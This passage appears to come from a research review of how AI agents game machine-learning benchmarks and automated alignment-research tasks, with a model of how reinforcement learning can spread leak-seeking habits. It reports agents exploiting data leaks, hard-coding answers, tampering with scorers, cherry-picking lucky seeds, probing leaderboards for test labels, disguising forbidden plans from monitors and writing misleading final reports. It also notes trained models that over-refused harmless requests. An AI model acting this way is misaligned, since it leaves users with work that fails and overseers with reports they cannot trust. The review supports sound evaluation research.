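The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the noise task. It fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, though not on the entity task. On the noise task, small tables are more tempting because random guesses can score higher on them by chance. The best of 30 random guessers would score about 73% on 20 test rows but only 50.7% on 20,000.

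### A rule against shortcuts

In half of the runs, the prompt told agents that a better score did not count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or any other shortcut specific to the benchmark. It also told them to drop any such experiment and report the problem. Although the prompt named two of the three planted shortcuts, the rate fell by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, by 24.4 points. DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance.

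The rule changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Where an agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share of write-ups in which it questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. In a smaller trial, agents also had to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure before submitting. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, 56.3% still involved reward hacking, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

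Another language model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges called reward hacking. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent described the shortcut as a successful method. In 16.6% it questioned whether the method was valid, and in 33.0% it made only general remarks about overfitting or generalisation. Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognised as invalid, but their figures support this for about one run in six. An agent that reports lower error from using entity averages has noticed the pattern, but it may regard using it as good modelling.

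### Shortcut or skill?

Many Kaggle competitors would regard it that way too. Without the rule, the agents were told to get the lowest error and were given the entity identifiers as ordinary data. A company forecasting next month's sales in its existing shops should use each shop's past sales. Using them is a mistake only if the model must predict for new shops, and the agents were not told that it would. The 54.0% rate with the rule is therefore better evidence of misconduct than the 60.2% rate without it.

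Even the lower figure includes programs that use a shortcut by accident. The judges were also instructed to count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if the program does well on the public rows and badly on the fresh ones. The smallest entity tables have 20 entities and 50 features, so a plain linear regression can fit every entity's offset unintentionally. In 272 of the 681 runs, neither judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the submitted code. The 2008 pneumonia contest had the same ambiguity, since a small technical choice could decide whether a model picked up the leak. Prasad and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how often agents will pursue inflated scores, but under this definition the rate of deliberate pursuit could well be lower than the reported rate.

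Other objections matter less. Agents could read the test labels, but that cannot explain the high rates on the first two tasks, because both shortcuts work from the training data alone. On the noise task, agents often read the labels to compare models, but the judges were told not to count this alone as reward hacking. GLM-5.2, a third judge from a model family not among the agents, labelled 59.5% of runs as reward hacking. Human reviewers agreed with each of the original judges in 19 of 25 cases, most of which were chosen because they were difficult.

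On the two tasks with numerical targets, the median error was 1.005 higher on fresh rows than on public ones in runs labelled reward hacking, and 0.012 higher in the other runs. The judges saw these scores, so the gap does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the programs from the labelled runs failed on new data.

The planted shortcuts are much stronger than most real leaks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would find one in ordinary data. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the original code and data for 12 scientific prediction tasks. The agent gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by using test data to choose a model, reporting only a favourable part of the test set or writing the outputs straight into the program.

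Zhong and colleagues then repaired the tasks, kept the test set away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring. Auditing agents flagged none of the runs in the main experiment, which covered 25 tasks. The original materials often lacked clear metrics or fixed data splits, so the repairs may have helped as much as the hidden test set.

### Memorised verses

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) used a real problem from an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran. Given a computer transcript of a recording, a program had to identify the verses and divide the text between them, or recognise that the recording was not a recitation. The score adds up three kinds of error, and a program that never answers gets 2.0. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

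In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same recordings that determined the final score, and the failure reports printed the correct verse numbers. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. Codex's programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. One Codex program mapped one garbled transcript directly to its answer. The instructions did not forbid writing answers into the code.

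For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings and held back 107. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the held-out recordings and isolated the runs from one another. The isolation was necessary because a Codex run, since discarded, had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. These were the errors:

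| Run | Optimised score | Held-out score | Held-out score without non-recitation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

No memorised verse numbers remained, but four changes were made at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Codex's second run scored badly because it mistook one recording for a recitation. Only two held-out recordings were not recitations, so that mistake added 0.5. Without it, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude 0.121.

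The agent that had memorised answers in the first study wrote the better general program in the second, at least over three runs. Its very low optimised scores were still a poor guide to performance on new data, since two of its programs had roughly ten times as much error on the held-out recordings. The app now uses the best of these programs in place of one its developers built by hand.

### Changing the scorer

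An agent that can edit the scoring code can raise its score without a leak in the data. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three ordinary machine-learning tasks in a folder that also contained the scoring script. The agents tried to alter the script or its reported score in half of the runs. The file logs recorded no attempts to read the test data during training. When a clean outside copy of the script computed the score, tampering had no effect, but runs took 25–31% longer.

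The agents used two small, old language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, so the 50% rate is a poor guide to current agents. The rate was also the same for both models, and each model ran equally often with two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

The tests with scripted attacks are more informative. Protecting only the scorer did nothing to stop test-data leakage, and blocking only access to the test data did nothing to stop tampering with the scorer. Using both defences stopped both attacks. Neither defence would have stopped the first two shortcuts in BAITBENCH, because the scorer was already read-only and the leak was in the training data.

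### Newer models and clearer rules

In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the inputs for a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. Some columns, such as length of stay, leak information because they are known only after the prediction is due. When asked for the highest AUC without being given a prediction time, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose a leaking column in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither chose one in any of ten runs. With so few runs, each agent's true rate of choosing a leaking column under those instructions could still be as high as 31%.

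A simple program with no language model also chose every leaking column in all ten trials. It kept adding whichever column most improved the validation score. Selecting by score is therefore enough to produce this behaviour, without any intention to cheat.

Older models followed the rule less reliably. DeepSeek V3 still used a leaking column in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, although the detailed logs of those runs are missing. Bao and colleagues caution against crediting the improvement to the newer models alone, because the software around them may also have changed.

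The rule in LeakBench was also easier to apply than the one in BAITBENCH. In LeakBench, an agent can check each column against the time of admission, whereas in BAITBENCH it has to notice that the training and test rows are related. Specific bans also seem to have helped in a small preliminary trial by Prasad and colleagues, in which agents trained small language models to do well on a test. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the original rules, which forbade training on the test data, but in four of the five runs without those bans.

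However, specific rules do not always work. *PostTrainBench* (2026), the source of that task, reports that agents' notes showed they were well aware of the ban on test data, and that they mostly complied. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke the rules on one of the benchmarks.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate exploits in software tasks that agents had passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, the share of passed tasks with an exploit rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

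Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the internet and to old versions of the code, which may explain some of these changes. In many of the exploits, the agent found the official solution in a project's version history. An agent that no longer does this may still fail to notice that its training and test rows come from the same patients.

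## What did agents produce when research problems were scored by outcome?

Research can also be scored by outcome when one number measures how well a new method works. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI agents trying to raise such a number had done far better than two of its researchers. The agents also picked lucky runs and worked out test answers from their scores, as some Kaggle competitors have done. Their best method carried over to two other data sets, but another of their methods made no clear difference to a commercial model. Methods from a later Anthropic experiment with stricter checks held up better. In two tests of inventing methods, agents did worse than human researchers.

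### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves won't always be able to tell whether an answer is right. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. The goal is for the student to learn the task without copying the teacher's mistakes.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

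1. Train a small model on the true answers. This is the teacher, and its accuracy is $a_{\text{weak}}$.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. This is the student, with accuracy $a_{\text{student}}$.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the true answers. Its accuracy, $a_{\text{ceiling}}$, is what the student could have achieved with a perfect teacher.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

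$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 75%, the PGR is 0.75. The formula divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling, which magnifies small changes, so each point of student accuracy in this example adds 0.05 to the PGR.

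Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They recovered more than 20% of the gap on standard language tests, and often more than half with the largest students. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

### Nine agents and unlimited scoring

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from different ones.

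Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could share findings on a forum and copy the others' code. Wen and colleagues removed the true answers from the sandboxes. Agents could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR each time.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also kept to existing methods, while the agents could try anything. These differences favor the agents, but $18,000 is still cheap for such a large improvement.

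The PGR of 0.97 is closer to a public Kaggle score than a private one, because the agents could check every idea against the test data used to calculate that score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set. Selecting ideas by their test scores is unlikely to explain most of the rise on its own. In large Kaggle contests, Roelofs and colleagues mostly found that accuracy was inflated by no more than one or two percentage points. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, two points would add 0.10 to the PGR.

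One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, has a lot in common with a winning Kaggle entry. The method searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate true answers from false ones, and gives more weight to training examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student until its judgements are confident and don't change when the two answers swap places. Finally, it combines 16 versions of the student trained from different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training.

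Other methods were much simpler. One that scored 0.68 trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another researcher could try this on a different problem in an afternoon.

The agents did best when Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, as Kaggle teams can when they all start from one public notebook. Even without the directions, they reached almost three times the researchers' score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

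### The same tactics as on Kaggle

Wen and colleagues had prepared two further tasks, judging whether maths solutions were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They had tried to remove shortcuts from both. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not predict correctness.

The agents found other shortcuts. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents grouped the programs by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. They also wrote tests and ran the programs.

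Running the program defeated the purpose here, which was to learn what a student can gain from a weak teacher. It is still a sensible way to find out whether a program works, and a software company would want an agent to do it. The same issue arose with the patient numbers in the 2008 breast cancer contest.

Test data from other sources did not expose these shortcuts. The maths test included problems from a different competition, and the coding test included harder problems, but methods that relied on patterns in the data did well on those too. Leaks go undetected on a private leaderboard for a similar reason. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat data for the main search and kept the maths and coding tasks for checking whether methods carried over.

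Agents also selected random seeds that happened to score well. In an extreme case, an agent trained one method with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The competitor in the TrackML challenge who resubmitted an entry five times a day relied on the same kind of luck.

The agents also probed the leaderboard, using changes in their scores to recover the test answers for the five examples they were least certain about. Five answers add at most half a percentage point of accuracy on a test set of 1,000, so this tactic matters more as a warning than as an explanation of the 0.97.

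None of the researchers had predicted these tactics, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the tasks.

Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed the tactics only when the cap was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully but kept using the same tactics. A Kaggle team allowed five submissions a day could make 25 in the five days the agents worked, so an ordinary Kaggle limit would probably not have been enough. Wen and colleagues discuss the caps only briefly and give no scores for the capped runs.

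The agents' methods grew more complex as the PGR rose at first, but their complexity then stayed almost level while the PGR kept rising, whereas Kaggle stacks can keep growing. Wen and colleagues measured complexity by counting lines of code, counting lines in a short outline of each method, and having Claude rate the code. Complexity may have levelled off at a high point, since the method that scored 0.93 has four stages and 16 seeds.

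The agents also ran ablation studies as they worked and dropped most of the parts that did not help. Their logs included the failed ideas. Wen and colleagues say they could understand the methods, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect methods to become harder to understand and check if agents optimise for outcomes alone, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

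### Did the methods work on other problems?

To test whether the methods worked beyond one data set, Wen and colleagues applied two of them from the chat task to the maths and coding tasks. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the researchers' tuned methods achieved about half that. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

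A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring preferences, which was to ask the model for a single letter, was too crude.

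Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it scored 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale. The trial was also a harder test than most winning Kaggle models have faced. The medical models that researchers tested at other hospitals only had to make predictions for new patients, while this method had to train a different and much larger model on different data.

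### Ten alignment failures

Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more durable results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs (sycophancy), and following harmful instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

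Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that training had closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on the $B$ benchmarks, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_B)^{1/B}$, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the score is zero.

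According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues had also withheld a benchmark from the agents for each of the ten failures, and the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on it in every case. They then applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.

In almost every case, the chosen methods also passed a test with Petri, an automated audit tool that uses one language model to invent situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another to grade the response. Nobody had used Petri to select methods in this part of the study, so it was the closest equivalent to a private leaderboard.

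The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write a proposal. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for an average human proposal. But these figures compare the best of the agents' many attempts with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic reports a much smaller lead over the best human proposal, with Claude's best method performing 20% better. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

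Thirty runs that began with a proposal from the researchers did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

A monitoring program found attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

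### Why this study came out better

The agents in this study submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. They received only a total score for each benchmark and could not change one answer at a time to recover the labels. The model had to answer by itself, so the agents also could not solve a test question by running code or looking up a pattern in the other test examples.

Another difference was that people and programs looked at the method as well as the score. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for use of benchmark data or help from a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

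Using several benchmarks also seems to have mattered, because when Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. The April agents had only one score, a PGR from one kind of task.

The studies also set different standards for success. Beating an untrained model on a withheld benchmark is much easier than closing nearly all of the gap to a model trained on true answers. Some of the withheld benchmarks were also closely related to the ones the agents worked on. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark was a different set of games from the same collection, and for privacy, it was questions about a different regulation from the same benchmark.

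Wen and colleagues did not report how often their agents cheated, so the later study's rate of 2.4% cannot show whether agents had started to cheat less. The later study also used a newer model and stricter rules, and its monitor may have missed cheating that left no trace in the agent's written reasoning. Methods grew more complex over time for all ten failures, unlike in April. But at any stage of a run, the more complex methods scored no better or only slightly better.

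### How much was the top of the leaderboard worth?

Each agent team produced about 150 scored methods per failure, and the average benchmark had only about 200 test examples. If 150 methods each had an independent 50% chance of passing each of 200 examples, the highest score would be about nine points above the average by chance alone. The effect is smaller in practice because real methods resemble one another, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many methods inflates the result.

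For two failures, they ran the Petri audit on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle made the models much safer, but moving from there to the top took much of the agents' effort and made almost no further difference. Scores at the top of many Kaggle leaderboards are just as close together. Chen and colleagues had four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell whether the gains stop at the median or become too small to detect.

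### What the benchmarks leave out

Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered its score on any of three tests, which covered knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, though all of them lowered the instruction-following score, five by between 9.5 and 12 points. The checks therefore ruled out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss that users would notice.

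In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten kinds of safety at once, scored by Petri. This time, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model refused harmless requests more often than before. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed that check, so without it the winning method would have been one that made the model less helpful. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 made the model refuse too much.

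Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result was far better than that of the April trial on Sonnet 4, but it was optimising for the same audit used to measure that result, whereas Anthropic's own training has to serve many other purposes.

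Anthropic also notes that the study did not measure failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark, or test whether the improvements would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Petri results only approximate how a model behaves in real use.

Much of alignment research has no score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents doing such work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage it. Neither Anthropic study tests this, because both chose problems with a number to optimise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects more broadly that evaluations of AI agents as researchers are limited to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

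### Do agents invent methods or tune them?

Most of the methods in the study of ten failures were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. When Chen and colleagues had a language model reject proposals that were not novel enough, the agents found less familiar methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. On Petri, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual methods, but the new one for sycophancy did worse.

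*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. It asked agents to match SDPO, a recent human-invented training technique they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Working without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

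On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by adapting methods it already had access to. But its method slowed training, and the figure was 15% at equal training time, counting only changes within the scope of the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described old or ineffective methods as if they were new. Anyone using the agents would therefore have had to check every result.

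Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

The standard was demanding. Epoch AI picked a technique known to work, and most human researchers trying to beat a strong baseline with the same computing budget would presumably fail too. The test also used only one technique, which is a small sample.

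Agents have made real improvements on narrower problems. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable cut the training time of a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, after Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to beat the record. People had to regrade its work because other apparent gains came from gaming the rules. Prime Intellect, which ran 153 attempts by 18 models at a similar contest for small language models, has no strong conviction that methods found this way would help train real language models.

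Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, tested invention on 140 problems from 12 areas of machine learning. An agent could change only one part of a system, such as the rule for updating a model's parameters. It could not alter the scoring or, where size mattered, exceed a limit on the size of the model. It saw the code of at least three strong human methods and had to do well in at least three settings. On each measure, the worst human method counts as 0 and the best as 50, and the score for a problem is the geometric mean over its settings. These are the averages:

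| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The human average is below 50 because different methods are best in different settings. Claude outperformed the human methods in two areas, optimisation and robotics.

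When Lyu and colleagues asked agents for careful engineering instead of a new method, the weaker models did better, while Claude and Gemini scored about the same either way. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Original components were rare, and agents usually gave no reason why they should work.

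More searching did not solve this, and some kinds of search made the methods less general. Lyu and colleagues ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and selects programs, and a technique that trains the model during the search. Both used scores from only two of the three settings. Scores in those two settings held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden one fell. Ordinary revision over a few tests instead narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings for most models.

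Lyu and colleagues also let agents divide a fixed computing budget among experiments of different sizes, as researchers who train language models must. On five such problems, four of the five models did worse with this choice than with three full-size tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the human methods in MLS-Bench, but it reached 0.97 in Anthropic's April experiment. In the April experiment, it had hundreds of hours and unlimited scoring, and was compared with two people who had spent a week tuning four methods. In MLS-Bench, it had 20 actions and three tests per problem, and was compared with the best methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce in each field. Its lower score may therefore reflect a shorter search as well as stronger competition.

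## What changes when the score trains an agent instead of ranking a competitor?

Reinforcement learning over many tasks selects the habits that produce solutions, rather than a single solution as a Kaggle contest does. If a team wins a contest with a leak, the host gets one useless model, but the leak doesn't affect the next contest. In training, a high reward earned with a leak changes the parameters that the agent will use on every later task. An agent that has learned to look for leaks may keep doing so when it works for a hospital or a bank.

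### A hundred tasks, ten with leaks

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100 Kaggle-style tasks, ten of which have a leak, and that rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that never looks for leaks averages 0.60 on all the tasks. An agent that always looks finds every leak and gets 0.95 on those ten tasks. On the other 90 it averages $0.60 - c$, because searching leaves less time for modelling.

If a share $q$ of tasks leak, the ordinary reward is $a$ and the reward with a leak is $b$, always searching earns more on average when

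$$(1-q)(a-c)+qb>a,\quad\text{or}\quad c<\frac{q}{1-q}\,(b-a)$$

With ten leaks in 100 tasks, the limit is $0.35/9$, or about 0.039. These are some examples:

| Tasks with leaks | Cost of searching | Always searches | Never searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.617 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.602 | 0.600 |

In the top row, training favours the agent that always searches, although it is the worse modeller. It scores 0.58 on tasks without leaks, and its solutions to the ten tasks with leaks would fail in use.

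In practice, searching for a leak probably lowers an agent's score only slightly. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let their agent run for three days instead of one, the extra 48 hours raised its average percentile rank by 4.2 points, or less than a tenth of a point per hour. An hour in the first day adds more, so suppose that spending one on a search lowers the rank by 0.2 points, or 0.002 on the scale used here. One leaking task in about 175 would then be enough to favour searching, and at least four of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench leak.

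Penalising agents for time does not necessarily discourage them from searching for leaks. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, propose training agents to maximise reward per unit of time. A failed search then lowers the agent's reward rate, but finding a leak raises it by letting the agent finish early. Suppose ten of 100 tasks have a leak, modelling takes ten hours and a search takes one. An agent that always searches first spends 11 hours on each task without a leak and one hour on each task with one. This averages ten hours, the same as for an agent that never searches. If the searching agent has time to model properly after a failed search, it earns 0.635 per task, compared with 0.60 for the other agent. Its reward rate remains higher until a search takes more than about 1.6 hours.

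### How a habit spreads

An agent can learn a habit that its reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track such habits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that show a habit. After one update, that share changes by

$$\Delta p=p(1-p)\,(w_1-w_0)$$

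where $w_1$ is the average factor by which the update multiplies the probability of attempts with the habit, and $w_0$ is the same for attempts without it. The habit spreads if it tends to occur in well-rewarded attempts, whether or not it caused the reward. If no attempt ever shows it, $p$ is zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

The starting share therefore matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also explores this point. If each update multiplies the odds of searching by the same factor, a habit that starts in 1% of attempts needs 3.3 times as many updates to reach 50% of attempts as one that starts in 20%. Shortcuts are already common in agents' work, at least when they are easy to find, since more than half of the runs in BAITBENCH ended with a program that relied on one.

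Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint, such as a remark that someone had suggested answer D, and rewarded only correct answers. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers.

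This is the pattern of the 100 tasks on a small scale. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so a model gains nothing by following it. Once following hints helped on average, the models also followed them where it did not help. However, reading a hint takes no effort and every question included one, so we cannot tell from the experiment how rare leaks can be before training stops favouring a search for them. Soubki and colleagues also point out that the equation accounts for changes between two stages of training but does not forecast later ones.

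The choice of training algorithm can change the balance between the reward gained from leaks and the reward lost by searching. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. This reduces the advantage of a leak, because the leak widens the spread. For example, suppose there are ten leaks, searching lowers the reward by 0.02, the agent searches in half of its attempts, and rewards vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. With raw rewards, the leaks encourage searching about twice as strongly as the lost reward discourages it. After the division, the two effects are almost equal.

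### Training on Kaggle-style tasks so far

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on nine machine-learning tasks, five of them from MLE-bench. The model first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because a full attempt takes so long, reinforcement learning then covered one action at a time. The model started from a point in a recorded attempt, took a single action and received one of these rewards:

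- −1 if the action was invalid or the code failed.
- 0 if the action was valid but did not edit the code, or if the run hit a limit such as the available memory.
- After a successful edit, the improvement in the task's metric, divided by the distance between the starting program's score and the best human score.

Liu and colleagues then measured how far the agent improved on the starting program. The gain averaged 18.0% on three of the training tasks and 15.9% on ten MLE-bench tasks not used in training. Over all 13 tasks, the agent's gain averaged 16.4%. GPT-5 in the AIDE scaffold averaged 21.0% but cost far more to run.

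The average gain on unseen tasks comes mostly from two of them. The agent gained 73% on a task about whales and 52% on one about removing noise, together nearly four fifths of the summed gains. It gained less than 2% on six of the other eight. The results are good evidence that skills can transfer from a few training tasks, but weak evidence that they usually do.

Gains on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks, from almost nothing before reinforcement learning to about 3% with three tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and started reinforcement learning from a standard instruction-following model, the agent gained 13% on the training tasks but lost 12% on the unseen ones.

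This reward does little to directly encourage searching for leaks. Looking through the files earns 0 whatever the agent finds, and only the edit that uses a leak earns more. A reward for the whole attempt would also reinforce the search. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses GRPO with such a reward, based on the final submission's score on a hidden test set. The main obstacle is time, because earlier work has typically allowed agents up to 24 hours per task.

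Training can also favor actions that finish quickly. If the algorithm updates the agent whenever an action finishes, a one-minute action can produce ten updates in the time a ten-minute action produces one. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) corrects this by weighting each update by how long the action took. Copying answers from a log file takes seconds, so without such a correction, training could reinforce the use of leaks especially quickly. The paper also uses a language model to insert print statements into the agent's code, so that an attempt can earn partial credit for the steps it completes.

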